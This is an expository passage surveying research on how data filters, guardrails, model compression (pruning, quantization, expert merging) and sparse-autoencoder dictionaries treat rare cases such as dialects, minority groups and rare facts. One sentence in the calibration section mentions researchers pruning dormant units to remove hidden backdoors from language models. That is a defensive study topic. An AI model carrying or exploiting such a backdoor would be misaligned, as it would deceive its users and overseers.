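A filter can also affect people who are only the subject of a text. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, examined mentions of people in 102,727 English documents from Common Crawl. Their program looked up each named person's gender and country of birth in Wikidata, a public database, and also searched the documents for nationalities and gender terms.

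They then ran four filters on the sentences: a list of slurs, the C4 blocklist, the Dolma dataset's toxicity classifier, and the hate-speech classifier HateBERT. They also ran three guardrails, which are models that check prompts and answers for harmful content while a chatbot is in use. For four of these seven systems, the table gives the percentage of sentences each one flagged.

| Mentions of | C4 blocklist | Dolma classifier | Llama Guard | Qwen3Guard |
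|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5% | 23.0% | 21.5% | 43.6% |
| Transgender people | 76.8% | 20.5% | 38.1% | 68.3% |
| Men | 47.3% | 23.5% | 19.4% | 42.1% |
| Women | 61.4% | 25.5% | 30.1% | 56.5% |
| Western Europeans | 46.4% | 29.0% | 6.5% | 37.9% |
| Central Americans | 99.3% | 8.1% | 95.9% | 98.7% |

The blocklist and the guardrails flagged sentences about transgender people and women more often. The slur list, however, flagged sentences about transgender people less often than those about cisgender people (3.5% versus 5.7%), and HateBERT flagged almost nothing.

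Stranisci and colleagues calculated these percentages on sentences that at least one filter had already flagged, so they are much higher than the removal rates for ordinary text would be. They do not show how often filters remove a page about a transgender person. It is also uncertain which sentences the percentages are based on, because the four filters' rates for cisgender people add up to only 77%. The total would be at least 100% if every sentence was flagged by at least one of the four. The Central American figures are so extreme that they may come from many similar sentences on a few sites, such as sexual advertisements.

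### Was the removed text worth having?

Stranisci and colleagues asked two linguistics students to judge 500 of the sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged and 91.3% of what the guardrails flagged. For example, the Dolma classifier flagged a sentence about how doctors examine warts, and a student objected that removing it would lose health information. The students also wanted to remove some text that all four filters had passed, including an advertisement for sexual webcam shows.

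The percentages probably overstate the error rate, because the researchers chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed. The students also saw single sentences, while a training filter usually removes whole documents. A harmless sentence can come from a page that few people would want to keep.

Similarly, the C4 blocklist removed much of what its users wanted to remove, along with a good deal of ordinary text. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed documents by topic and found that only 31% were in largely sexual groups. Others dealt with medicine, law or politics. But when they read a sample of removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay", only 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were inoffensive or non-sexual.

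More text in a dialect does not always benefit its speakers. The native speakers who worked with Deas and colleagues judged that about a quarter of the African American Language left in C4 reinforced stereotypes, and the share was higher in the text that the blocklist removed. But they rarely agreed on which texts did so. Some of the text was imitation, such as posts by companies' social media accounts. Lucy and colleagues add that some website owners may want developers to leave their pages out.

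### Does filtering make the model worse?

Developers filter training text because it usually improves results when computing power is limited. In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, models with a billion parameters did better when trained on the top 10% of documents than on a collection without a quality classifier. Mohri and colleagues examined what happens when computing power is not the limit.

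The researchers took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions of it, using the filters in the first table. They trained models of several sizes on each version for different lengths of time, often repeating the same text many times. They then measured loss, which is lower when a model predicts the next token better.

The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better when trained on four of the five filtered versions than on the full sample, and more training seemed unlikely to change that. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the full sample than on any filtered version. The larger the model, the earlier this happened.

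The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, which could be too few for a large model. Mohri and colleagues repeated the test with 100 million tokens of equally filtered text, and training on the full sample still gave better results. They also added documents with the words in random order, which still contain information about which words tend to occur together. Adding them hurt the smallest model but lowered the loss of the 330-million-parameter model.

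Larger collections need more training before unfiltered text outperforms filtered text. A model with a billion parameters needed about one pass over the 670-million-token sample, but ten passes over a sample of 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues estimate that the full collection of 240 trillion tokens would outperform RefinedWeb's filtering at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. That is about 2,000 times their figure for the largest current training runs, so developers still have a good reason to filter.

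Mohri and colleagues explain the effect of size with a simple mathematical model. Text comes from k separate tasks, and a linear model has room for r of them. If r is at least k, the model can learn every task, and poor text does not interfere with good text. If r is smaller, the lowest possible error rises by

σ²ᵣ₊₁ + … + σ²ₖ,

where each σ² measures how much one of the tasks that do not fit contributes to the average error. When the tasks are equally strong and do not overlap, σ² is proportional to how often the task occurs. With tasks that make up 90%, 9% and 1% of the text and room for two, the best solution is to ignore the 1% task. Size is then a capacity limit, and it can make a small model neglect a rare dialect even if no filter removed it.

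These experiments do not show how filtering affects rare groups, because the loss is an average over three collections of mostly standard text. One is C4, which has already been filtered with the blocklist. Another is FineWeb-Edu, where only about one document in 110,000 has the African American Language label. The third is text that a language model wrote. In C4, about 0.07% of documents have the label. If a model's loss on those documents rose by one point, its average loss would rise by only about 0.0007 on C4 and about 0.0002 over all three collections. *BERnaT* (2025), a study of Basque language models, argues for training and testing models on a wide range of dialects and registers instead.

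Testing groups separately does reveal differences. In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) gave current models, including GPT-5.5, reasoning problems in standard English and in African American English. Models of every family and size did worse on the African American English versions. Yang then had nine smaller models read the problems letter by letter to see whether the tokenizer was responsible. The gap grew in five and shrank in four, so the tokenizer does not seem to be the main cause.

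Filters could be part of the cause, but so could a shortage of such text online or the later stages of training. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, says that gaps of this kind often result from how developers collect and filter data. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) more cautiously calls the link an association. *SLAyiNG* (2025) found that quality scores, but not toxicity scores, correlated with how well a trained model predicted queer slang terms. This correlation may point to filtering, but unusual wording could also explain it by both lowering the quality score and making a text hard to predict.

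To isolate the effect of a filter, researchers have to train the same model with and without it and test each group separately. *FineVision* (2025) reports that Pouget and colleagues did something close to this in 2024 with models that learn from captioned images. Keeping only English captions raised scores on benchmarks centred on Western countries, but it also weakened the models' knowledge of other cultures and made them less accurate for underrepresented socioeconomic groups.

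## Does pruning or compressing a model harm rare cases most?

A trained model is often too large or too slow for the computers that have to run it, so developers compress it. Pruning can remove individual weights, whole layers or experts. Experts are parallel subnetworks found in some models, and only a few of them process each token. Quantization keeps every weight but stores it less precisely. A model with eight billion weights takes up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits.

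Compressed models often score nearly as well as the originals on average. Early studies of image classifiers found that the losses were mostly on unusual images and small groups. Results for language models are less consistent. In one large comparison, the models lost a larger share of their common knowledge than of their rare knowledge.

### How calibration data affect what is lost

The simplest pruning method, magnitude pruning, removes the smallest weights. Most newer methods also run a small sample of text, the calibration data, through the model to estimate how much each part contributes. Wanda, for example, gives each weight w the score

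|w| × ‖x‖,

where ‖x‖ is the overall strength of the input that the weight receives (the square root of the sum of its squared values over all calibration tokens). Wanda then removes the weights with the lowest scores.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, calibrated Wanda on 32 passages of 512 tokens from C4, or 16,384 tokens. Suppose one input has the value 1 on every token. Its strength is √16,384 = 128, so a weight of 0.05 on that input scores 6.4. Another input has the value 1 on four tokens and zero on the rest. Its strength is 2, so a weight of 1 on that input scores 2. Wanda would remove the second weight first, even though it is 20 times as large. If the sample lacked those four tokens, the second weight would score zero, however large it was.

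This works like a minimum-support cutoff, with support measured in the calibration sample. A kind of input that occurs on average once in 16,384 tokens has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of that size. If it is absent, the sample provides no evidence that the weights needed for it do anything. Some security researchers use this effect deliberately, pruning units that stay dormant on ordinary inputs to try to remove hidden backdoors.

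Magnitude pruning uses no calibration data and would keep the larger weight, but it does much more damage overall, so developers have a good reason to calibrate. When Wu and colleagues removed half the weights from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, its perplexity on ordinary text rose from 7.1 to 12.7 with Wanda and to 178 with magnitude pruning.

Quantization keeps every weight but rounds it, so different weights can become identical. With 2 bits, a weight can take only four values. If these are −1, −0.33, 0.33 and 1, weights of 0.1 and 0.5 both become 0.33. Methods such as GPTQ and AWQ use calibration data to limit the rounding errors that would change the model's output most, so they too can neglect inputs missing from that data.

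### Hard examples and small groups

The first evidence that compression has uneven effects came from image classifiers. In 2019, Hooker and colleagues studied the images that pruned and unpruned models classified differently, which they called "pruned identified exemplars" (PIEs). *As easy as PIE* (Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues, 2025) reports that many of these images had the wrong label, were of poor quality or showed several objects, and that people also found them harder to classify.

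Later studies looked at how compression affects different groups of people, and their results were mixed. Wu and colleagues cite Hooker and colleagues (2020) and Tran and colleagues (2022), who found that compression consistently increased errors on underrepresented groups. Wu and colleagues also cite two studies from 2024 in which moderate quantization made models fairer.

Tropeano and colleagues looked for PIEs in text, using Google's BERT and an older type of network called a BiLSTM. The models had to classify film reviews, news stories and research abstracts, and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers trained 30 copies of each model and of each pruned version, all from different random starting points. They counted an example as a PIE if the most common prediction of the 30 pruned copies differed from that of the 30 unpruned ones. Using many copies matters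 because two training runs of the same model will disagree on some examples even without pruning.

With the best of the eight pruning methods, removing half of BERT's weights made 5% of the sentence pairs PIEs, and removing 99% made 28% PIEs. PIEs tended to be longer than other texts and to contain more difficult words. They were also common among the examples that had the most influence during training. The researchers measured influence by the distance between the model's predicted probabilities and the correct label early in training, so a high value may simply mean that an example is difficult or mislabelled.

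Pruning reduced accuracy much more on PIEs than on the whole test set. This largely follows from how PIEs are defined, because pruning can hardly change accuracy on examples where the pruned and unpruned models give the same answer. The distribution of PIEs in the two datasets with many categories (23 and 54) is more informative. Outside the most frequent categories, PIEs were spread roughly in proportion to category size, so an example from a rare category was not much more likely to be affected than one from a moderately common category. Difficulty seems to have mattered more than rarity, at least in these older and much smaller models.

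### A test with common and rare facts

Wu and colleagues tested the effect of rarity more directly, with factual questions. They applied 11 compression methods at various strengths to Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 2, each with eight or nine billion parameters. Their main test was PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions about people, places and works. They divided the questions into three equal groups (head, middle and tail) by how many views the subject's Wikipedia page had received. The models had to answer from memory, and an answer counted as correct if it contained any of the accepted answers.

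Before compression, Llama answered 26% of the questions correctly. It did about 30 percentage points better on the head than on the other two groups, which implies scores of roughly 46% for the head and 16% for the middle and the tail. A loss of ten points would therefore mean very different things in different groups. To allow for this, Wu and colleagues calculated each group's retention rate,

r_g = accuracy of the compressed model on group g / accuracy of the original model on group g,

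and compared it with the retention rate r for all questions together. The difference, in percentage points, is the relative retention shift:

RS_g = (r_g − r) × 100.

A negative shift means that a group lost a larger share of its correct answers than the dataset as a whole did. The following example has 100 questions per group, with starting scores close to Llama's and invented scores after compression.

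| | Head | Middle | Tail | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct before compression | 46 | 16 | 16 | 78 |
| Correct after compression | 30 | 10 | 13 | 53 |
| Retention rate | 65.2% | 62.5% | 81.3% | 67.9% |
| Relative retention shift | −2.7 | −5.4 | +13.3 | – |

The compressed model still does best on the head, with 30 correct answers against 13 for the tail, but it has lost 35% of its correct answers in the head and only 19% in the tail. The head's shift is small because the head supplies most of the correct answers and so largely determines the overall rate.

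The real results followed this pattern. Wu and colleagues compared 105 combinations of model, method and strength on PopQA. The tail had a higher retention rate than the head in 104 of them. The only exception was Qwen3 with 4-bit AWQ, where the two rates differed by just 1.5 points. The head nevertheless remained the most accurate group unless compression had all but destroyed the model. The size of the shifts depended on the method:

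| Compression, all three models | Shift for the tail | Shift for the head |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit quantization (GPTQ, AWQ, OmniQuant) | within 5.3 points of zero | within 5.3 points of zero |
| Half of all weights removed | +16.5 to +28.4 | −1.3 to −13.8 |
| Half of the weights removed from each small block of weights | +22.7 to +39.5 | −3.6 to −14.4 |

ShortGPT, which removes whole layers, widened the gap between tail and head to 42–53 points when it removed 10% to 15% of the layers. The gap shrank again at 25%, as the models lost most of their knowledge.

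The pattern was weaker on a second test, Head-to-Tail, which has 18,171 questions about films, books, academic research and general knowledge. The tail had a higher retention rate than the head in 82 of 105 combinations, and the differences were smaller.

### Could low scores or lucky guesses explain the result?

Retention rates can overstate how well a group with a low starting score withstands compression, because compression also makes some wrong answers right. If 3% of wrong answers became correct by chance, the tail, with a starting score of 16, would gain about 2.5 correct answers per 100 questions, and the head, with a starting score of 46, would gain about 1.6. These gains would raise the retention rate by about 16 percentage points in the tail but by less than four in the head.

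Wu and colleagues also reported the share of previously correct answers that became wrong, which avoids this problem. When ShortGPT removed 5% of Llama's layers, that share was 19% in the tail and between 38% and 40% in the other two groups. The middle group started with about the same low score as the tail but lost about as large a share as the head, so a low starting score cannot fully explain the tail's smaller loss.

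Guessing is harder to rule out. Someone who has never heard of an athlete may still answer "football" when asked which sport the athlete plays, and will often be right. A compressed model can likewise keep producing such common answers after compression has removed the facts.

Suppose a model has stored 40% of the head facts and 6.7% of the tail facts, and gets 10% of the remaining questions right by chance. It will score 46% on the head and 16% on the tail, as Llama did. Now suppose compression erases 40% of the stored head facts and 70% of the stored tail facts. The scores fall to 31.6% and 11.8%, which gives retention rates of 69% for the head and 74% for the tail. The tail has the higher retention rate even though compression erased a much larger share of its stored facts. Chance successes would also make the second measure understate the damage, because an answer that was right by chance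 can stay right after compression.

Wu and colleagues did not test for guessing. Since the middle group did not share the tail's advantage, guessing can explain that advantage only if answers were easier to guess in the tail than in the middle. This is possible if the two groups contain different mixes of questions. Researchers could check by answering each question with the most common answer for its type and measuring how often that is correct in each group.

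The share of previously correct answers that became wrong was higher for common (head) facts than for rare (tail) facts in 93 of 105 combinations on PopQA, but in only 48 of 105 on Head-to-Tail. The advantage of rare facts therefore depends on the question set.

There is also a selection effect, because Llama could answer few of the questions about tail facts to begin with, and those it got right may have been unusually easy or well covered in its training text. Page views only roughly indicate how often a fact appears in that text, and even the least popular subjects in PopQA are well known enough to have a Wikipedia page.

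The results are still strong evidence against the prediction that compression erases rare facts first. They are weaker evidence that rare facts survive compression better than common ones, and they provide little evidence about facts much rarer than those in PopQA's tail.

Small average losses also hide many changes in which answers are correct. After 4-bit GPTQ compression, Llama gave wrong answers to 22% of the PopQA questions it had previously answered correctly. Overall accuracy fell much less than these errors alone would have caused, so many other answers must have become right. The compressed model's confidence scores gave little warning of the new errors. Wu and colleagues calculated these scores from the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answers, adjusted to match how often such answers were correct. Median confidence in the newly wrong answers was 50% in the tail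 and 60% in the head.

The changes can be even larger in small groups. On a test of gender stereotypes about occupations, one pruning method reduced Llama's preference for stereotypical answers by 2.2 percentage points overall, but by 53 points for sentences about female secretaries, from 71.9% to 18.8%. These percentages would fit a group of only 32 sentences, and the 95% confidence interval for the fall is 14 to 78 points. This was also the largest change among many occupations and methods, so chance probably exaggerated it. Wu and colleagues call for an analysis that accounts for such selection.

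### Removing experts that are rarely used

Expert pruning is the clearest example of a frequency cutoff inside a model. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Qwen3.5-122B has 256 experts per layer and uses eight for each token. All the experts have to stay in memory, and they hold 116 billion of the model's 122 billion parameters (Tseng, Kaul and colleagues, 2026, *Higher-Order Pruning of Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Language Models*). The obvious way to save memory is to remove the experts that handle the fewest calibration tokens.

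In *PRIME*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that 24.5% of the experts in Qwen3-30B were almost never used on a sample of 32 sequences of 2,048 tokens, taken from web text, code and mathematics. The model has 128 experts per layer and uses eight for each token, so the average expert handled about 4,100 of the 65,536 tokens. An expert that handled almost none may be useless, or it may be needed for a language or subject that the sample did not include.

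Developers can merge experts instead of deleting them, which sounds gentler. Huang and colleagues group similar experts and replace each group with a weighted average,

W′ = Σ fᵢWᵢ / Σ fᵢ,

where Wᵢ holds the weights of expert i and fᵢ is its frequency of use. If one expert handled 8,000 tokens and another handled two, the second contributes 0.025% of the result. Huang and colleagues note that merging then amounts to pruning, because the average is practically identical to the common expert. The developer's records would still show that the two experts had been merged, but almost nothing of the rare one is left in the model.

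The reason for weighting by frequency is that it limits the average error. Under certain assumptions, Huang and colleagues prove that the expected error is at most

L × Σ fᵢ ‖wᵢ − w′ᵢ‖,

where wᵢ is the original expert, w′ᵢ is its replacement and L is a constant. An expert that is almost never active adds almost nothing to this sum, even if its replacement is completely different. The formula also takes no account of how serious an error would be.

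Weighting by frequency helps on ordinary tests. With 72 of 128 experts left in each layer, it raised the average score on coding from 65.6 to 72.1 and on multiple-choice questions from 56.0 to 60.4. Merging 128 experts into 96 also reduced the memory needed for the weights by 24%, and in one test with long outputs the model produced text 1.74 times as fast. But the benchmarks were mostly standard English ones, and Huang and colleagues warn that they may miss changes in other languages or in safety-critical uses. The benchmarks also could not show whether the nearly idle experts had mattered for anything unusual.

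### Rarely used does not mean useless

In *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning*, He, Ding and colleagues (2026) removed the least-used experts from two models and tested them on seven sets of mathematics problems. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B has 32 experts per layer, and its average score fell from 77.9 to 64.5 when only the 24 most used were kept. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite's average fell from 79.7 to 69.4 when 48 of its 64 experts were kept.

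The averages hide large differences between the tests. DeepSeek's score fell only from 94.3 to 93.2 on MultiArith, a set of short arithmetic problems, but from 82.6 to 49.0 on GSM8K, a set of school word problems that take several steps to solve.

He and colleagues also kept all of GPT-OSS-20B's experts but let the model use two per token instead of four. It scored 70.3, higher than the pruned model with four active experts. Having all the experts to choose from apparently helped more than using more of them at once. He and colleagues conclude that rarely used experts hold essential knowledge.

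The experiment shows that low use is a poor sign that an expert is dispensable. But the researchers did not compare these results with removing a quarter of the experts at random, so we cannot tell whether rarely used experts matter more or less than others. The experiment also tested school mathematics, which is not a rare task.

Salim, Wu and colleagues (2026) got a very different result with the same model in *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*. They also kept 24 of GPT-OSS-20B's 32 experts per layer, but the pruned model's scores matched or slightly exceeded the original's. After calibration on C4, for example, accuracy rose from 56.3% to 61.7% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and from 36.5% to 38.9% on MathQA, a mathematics test. The model did worse than the original only after losing about half of its experts.

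The main difference is probably how the researchers chose which experts to keep. Salim and colleagues tried different sets of experts in each layer and kept the set whose combined output was closest to the full layer's. This method can keep an expert that few tokens use if removing it would change the output a lot, and it can drop a heavily used expert if others do nearly the same work. The tests and the way the models had to answer also differed, so the choice of experts may not explain the whole gap.

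### REAP compared with frequency pruning

REAP, short for router-weighted expert activation pruning, is another method that looks beyond frequency. For each token x, the router gives every chosen expert k a weight g_k(x), which determines how much of the expert's output f_k(x) goes into the result. REAP's score is the average size of this contribution over the set X_k of tokens that use the expert:

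S_k = (1 / |X_k|) × Σ g_k(x) ‖f_k(x)‖.

Frequency pruning uses only |X_k|, the number of calibration tokens an expert handles. Suppose expert A handles 1,000 tokens with a typical contribution of 0.2, and expert B handles ten with a typical contribution of 2. Frequency pruning would remove B first, whereas REAP would remove A first, because it divides by |X_k| and so doesn't lower an expert's score for handling few tokens.

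Tseng and colleagues compared the two methods on three models. They calibrated each method once on short coding tasks and once on records of AI agents fixing software bugs. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks after they removed 25% of the experts.

| Model | Unpruned | Frequency, coding tasks | REAP, coding tasks | Frequency, agent records | REAP, agent records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
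| Qwen3.5-35B | 48.9 | 43.9 | 48.7 | 30.4 | 47.1 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 39.3 | 40.1 | 39.2 | 28.7 | 36.4 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 46.8 | 37.2 | 42.1 | 27.0 | 42.1 |

Frequency pruning did far worse when calibrated on the agent records than on coding tasks. Qwen3.5-35B scored 92.2 on GSM8K before pruning. After frequency pruning, it scored 91.9 with calibration on coding tasks but 15.4 with calibration on the agent records. With REAP, it scored 93.7 and 92.7, respectively. The experts needed for school mathematics were presumably active too rarely in the agent records to pass the frequency cutoff.

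GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had the opposite problem. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of agents on real software problems, its score fell from 28.7 to 1.1 after frequency pruning calibrated on the short coding tasks, but only to 22.5 when calibrated on the agent records. With REAP, it scored above 33 with either set of calibration data. Qwen3.5-122B's score, however, rose slightly, from 50.2 to 52.0, after frequency pruning calibrated on the short tasks.

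Tseng and colleagues ranked five pruning methods in 54 combinations of model, calibration data, pruning rate and type of test. Frequency pruning came last in 43 of them and REAP in five.

### How much does the choice of calibration data matter?

These results help explain why studies disagree about calibration. Salim and colleagues found that adding calibration data made little difference once they had a small number of sequences. Broad web text worked about as well as mathematics problems, even when they tested the model on mathematics. When pruning was moderate, calibrating in English preserved performance in Arabic, German, French, Japanese, Russian and Chinese.

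REAP was similarly robust. Its average scores differed by less than three points between the two calibration sets in all three models, even though it removed somewhat different experts each time. The average overlap that Tseng and colleagues report implies that about three-quarters of the removed experts were the same with both sets. Many experts thus seem able to replace one another on common tasks. Salim and colleagues suggest that this is because developers usually train the router to spread tokens evenly, which leads several experts to learn similar things.

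The evidence for robustness has limits that matter for rare cases. As Salim and colleagues removed more experts, performance fell faster when the calibration language did not match the test language. They tested only seven languages, all widely used, and none like Shan or Amharic, which might depend on a few experts that English text seldom activates.

REAP can also do badly on particular tests while doing well on average. When it removed only 10% of GLM-4.5-Air's experts after calibration on coding tasks, the GSM8K score fell from 90.9 to 89.9, but the PopQA score almost halved, from 30.2 to 16.2. Frequency pruning left a PopQA score of 21.4 at the same pruning rate, and it also beat REAP on this test at every higher rate. One possible reason is that experts that contribute little to each token may still supply many facts if they are active often. Tseng and colleagues did not split the questions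 by popularity, so it is unclear whether the lost facts were mostly rare or common. The two Qwen models scored only 0.35 on PopQA even before pruning, so they cannot be used to check this result.

Huang and colleagues also found that using REAP to remove a quarter of the experts from Qwen3.5-122B lowered its average coding score only from 91.7 to 90.4, but lowered its score on LongBench, a test with long documents, from 54.3 to 37.8.

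Tseng and colleagues propose a method called HOPE that also accounts for how strongly pairs of experts contribute together. It averages over only the tokens that activate both experts, so an important combination does not score lower for being rare. HOPE had the best average rank of the five methods, especially when half of the experts were removed. But if no calibration token activates an expert, HOPE has nothing to average and sets the value to zero, so removing that expert appears harmless even if it matters for inputs outside the sample.

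## Are dead features in interpretability tools empty, or only rare?

Interpretability tools don't change the model, but they can hide rare cases from the people studying it. One widely used tool, the sparse autoencoder, represents a model's internal activity as a few active features from a large learned dictionary. Some features may never activate during a test. Researchers call these features dead and usually ignore them.

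A dead feature may represent nothing, or something too rare to appear in the test. Most of the evidence points to faulty training, although a short test cannot rule out rarity. Rare concepts that never get a feature are probably a bigger loss.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

At each token, a layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, its activations. A single number is hard to interpret because models seem to represent many more concepts than the list has entries. They appear to represent each concept as a direction, which is a pattern across many entries. A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover these directions.

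Let x be the activations at one token. The autoencoder first calculates how strongly each feature i is active:

fᵢ(x) = max(0, wᵢ · x + cᵢ),

where wᵢ and cᵢ are numbers set during training. It then rebuilds the activations from the features:

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ,

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and b is a constant. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained their autoencoders to minimize the average over many tokens of

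‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds a penalty, scaled by λ, for every active feature, so most features stay at zero. Many newer autoencoders drop the second term and keep only the k strongest features.

To find out what a feature represents, researchers look at the text that activates it most. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, responds to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

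### When does a feature count as dead?

Templeton and colleagues called a feature dead if it did not fire in a sample of 10 million tokens. A feature that fires on average once in 100 million tokens has an expected count of 0.1 in that sample, so the chance that it never fires there is e^(−0.1), or about 90%. Other projects use shorter windows. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues, 2025) treated a feature as dead during training if it had not fired for 100,000 tokens.

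| Feature fires once in | Chance of silence in 100,000 tokens | Chance of silence in 10 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 0.005% | practically zero |
| 1 million | 90% | 0.005% |
| 10 million | 99% | 37% |
| 100 million | 99.9% | 90% |
| 1 billion | 99.99% | 99% |

These figures assume that activations are independent. In real text, rare cases cluster, which makes a rare feature even more likely not to fire in a given sample. Even without clustering, researchers would need about 300 million tokens for a 95% chance of seeing the once-in-100-million feature fire.

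### Why dictionaries favour common concepts

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, explain with a simple model which concepts get a feature. Each concept is either present or absent at a token, and concept i is present in a share pᵢ of tokens. A concept without a feature adds 1 to the loss whenever it is present. A concept with a feature adds only λ. Giving concept i a feature therefore lowers the average loss by

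pᵢ(1 − λ).

A dictionary with room for N features lowers the loss most by representing the N most frequent concepts, regardless of how dangerous any concept is. If λ is 0.1, a feature for a concept that occurs once in 1,000 tokens lowers the loss by 0.0009 per token, while one for a concept that occurs once in a million lowers it by 0.0000009. The dictionary's size is therefore a capacity limit, like the size of a tokenizer's vocabulary.

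A common concept may also take up more than one feature. Some concepts vary continuously, like a position on a circle, and an autoencoder can describe them more accurately with several features that each cover part of the range. Suppose such a concept occurs once in 100 tokens and an extra feature would lower the loss by 0.001 each time it occurs. That feature would save an average of 0.00001 per token, about 11 times as much as a feature for the once-in-a-million concept.

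In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, a dictionary of 100 million features covered only 3 million concepts, because one common concept took up most of the features. They left open whether this happens in real models. When they trained small autoencoders on shapes whose points varied in distance from the centre, extra features soon stopped helping.

### What the Claude 3 Sonnet study found

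Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on activations from the middle of the model. The share of dead features rose steeply with size:

| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Left alive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | about 1 million |
| 4 million | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 34 million | 65% | about 12 million |

The third dictionary has eight times as many features as the second, but only about four times as many live ones.

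The researchers then tested how a concept's frequency affects its chance of having a feature. They chose 100 to 200 names in each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals and foods) and counted how often each name occurred in text similar to the autoencoders' training data. In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. For the largest dictionary, that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. By this rule, finding a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take roughly a billion live features.

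The frequencies are approximate, since a search for "lead" also finds the verb. The autoencoders' training text was very similar to Claude's, so the study does not show whether rare concepts lacked features because they were rare in the autoencoders' training text or because they were rare in Claude's.

Another test used the boroughs of London. Claude could list all of them and name dozens of streets in many, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the boroughs in the largest dictionary. They examined only the five strongest features for each name, so they may have missed some. Other boroughs may be represented by a combination of features. For example, they point out that one feature for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. Someone looking for a single New York City feature would then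 not find it, even though the dictionary contained the information.

Concepts start to drop out of the largest dictionary at a frequency close to the lowest that the test for dead features could detect. A feature that fires once in 12 million tokens has a 43% chance of not firing in 10 million. Some of the 22 million dead features could therefore be working detectors of rare concepts. But Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce the number of dead features, and later research has found training faults unrelated to rarity.

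### Features that are dead from the start

Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained identical autoencoders on models of language, images, proteins and genomes. Almost no features were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structure of proteins and other molecules. Most of these features were dead before training began.

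The cause is that some entries in a model's activations are large and almost constant. Let μ be the average of the activations over all tokens. If the offset cᵢ starts at zero, the input to a feature is

wᵢ · x = wᵢ · μ + wᵢ · (x − μ).

Part of each feature's input is the same at every token, and only the rest depends on the text. Suppose one entry in the model's activation vector is always about 1,000 while the others vary by about 1. A feature whose random starting weight on that entry is −0.01 gets −10 from it at every token, so the other entries almost never bring the total above zero. A feature with a weight of +0.01 gets +10 and is always active. A feature that never fires also gets no training signal to change its weights, so it tends to stay dead.

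Simon and colleagues measure the imbalance by γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖, the size of the average relative to the size of the variation between tokens. In a test with 100,000 samples, they predict that the share of features whose input never rises above zero at the start is

Φ(−4.26 / γ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. This gives 0.001% for a γ of 1, but 39% for a γ of 15, roughly AlphaFold3's value. In autoencoders that keep only the k strongest features, many more are dead because they never rank among the top k. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the first cause of death and 0.89 with the second.

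Subtracting the average from the activations cut the share of features that were dead at the start from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3, and from 83% to almost zero on the protein model ESM3. This left more features available to represent real concepts. On ESM3, an ordinary dictionary of 8,192 features captured 73 of 187 known biological concepts, while a dictionary of 2,048 features with the average subtracted captured 100.

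This is strong evidence that most of the dead features in these models were wasted places in the dictionary. It is less clear how far this applies to Claude 3 Sonnet, because although Simon and colleagues trained autoencoders without any dead features on every language model they tried, their dictionaries were much smaller than Anthropic's. Other faults can also kill features. On the genome model Evo1, about 58% of features were still dead after training with the average subtracted, because four directions out of 4,096 accounted for 99% of the variation. Large learning rates and sparsity penalties can also kill features.

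### Features that fire very rarely

Some features that count as dead fire occasionally. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) observed this using artificial data built from 16,384 known features, so they could compare what an autoencoder learned with those features. It happened mainly when they limited the autoencoder to a few features per sample.

In this case, such features cannot have been good detectors of something very rare, though they look like them. The rarest true feature occurs about once in 2,000 samples, or some 500 times in the million samples the researchers used to count dead features, so a working detector would have fired often. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso concluded that training had settled on a poor solution.

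They also found that a dictionary can have no dead features and still be poor. One type of autoencoder, which picks its features one after another, never had dead features in their tests and reconstructed the data best, but its features matched the true ones poorly.

Bouzid and colleagues found a rare feature that seems meaningful in MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that drafts reports on chest X-rays. The feature, one of 16,384 in their dictionary, was active on only 159 of 500,000 sampled tokens, or 0.03%. A language model described it as "Elevation of the hemidiaphragm", meaning that one half of the diaphragm sits too high.

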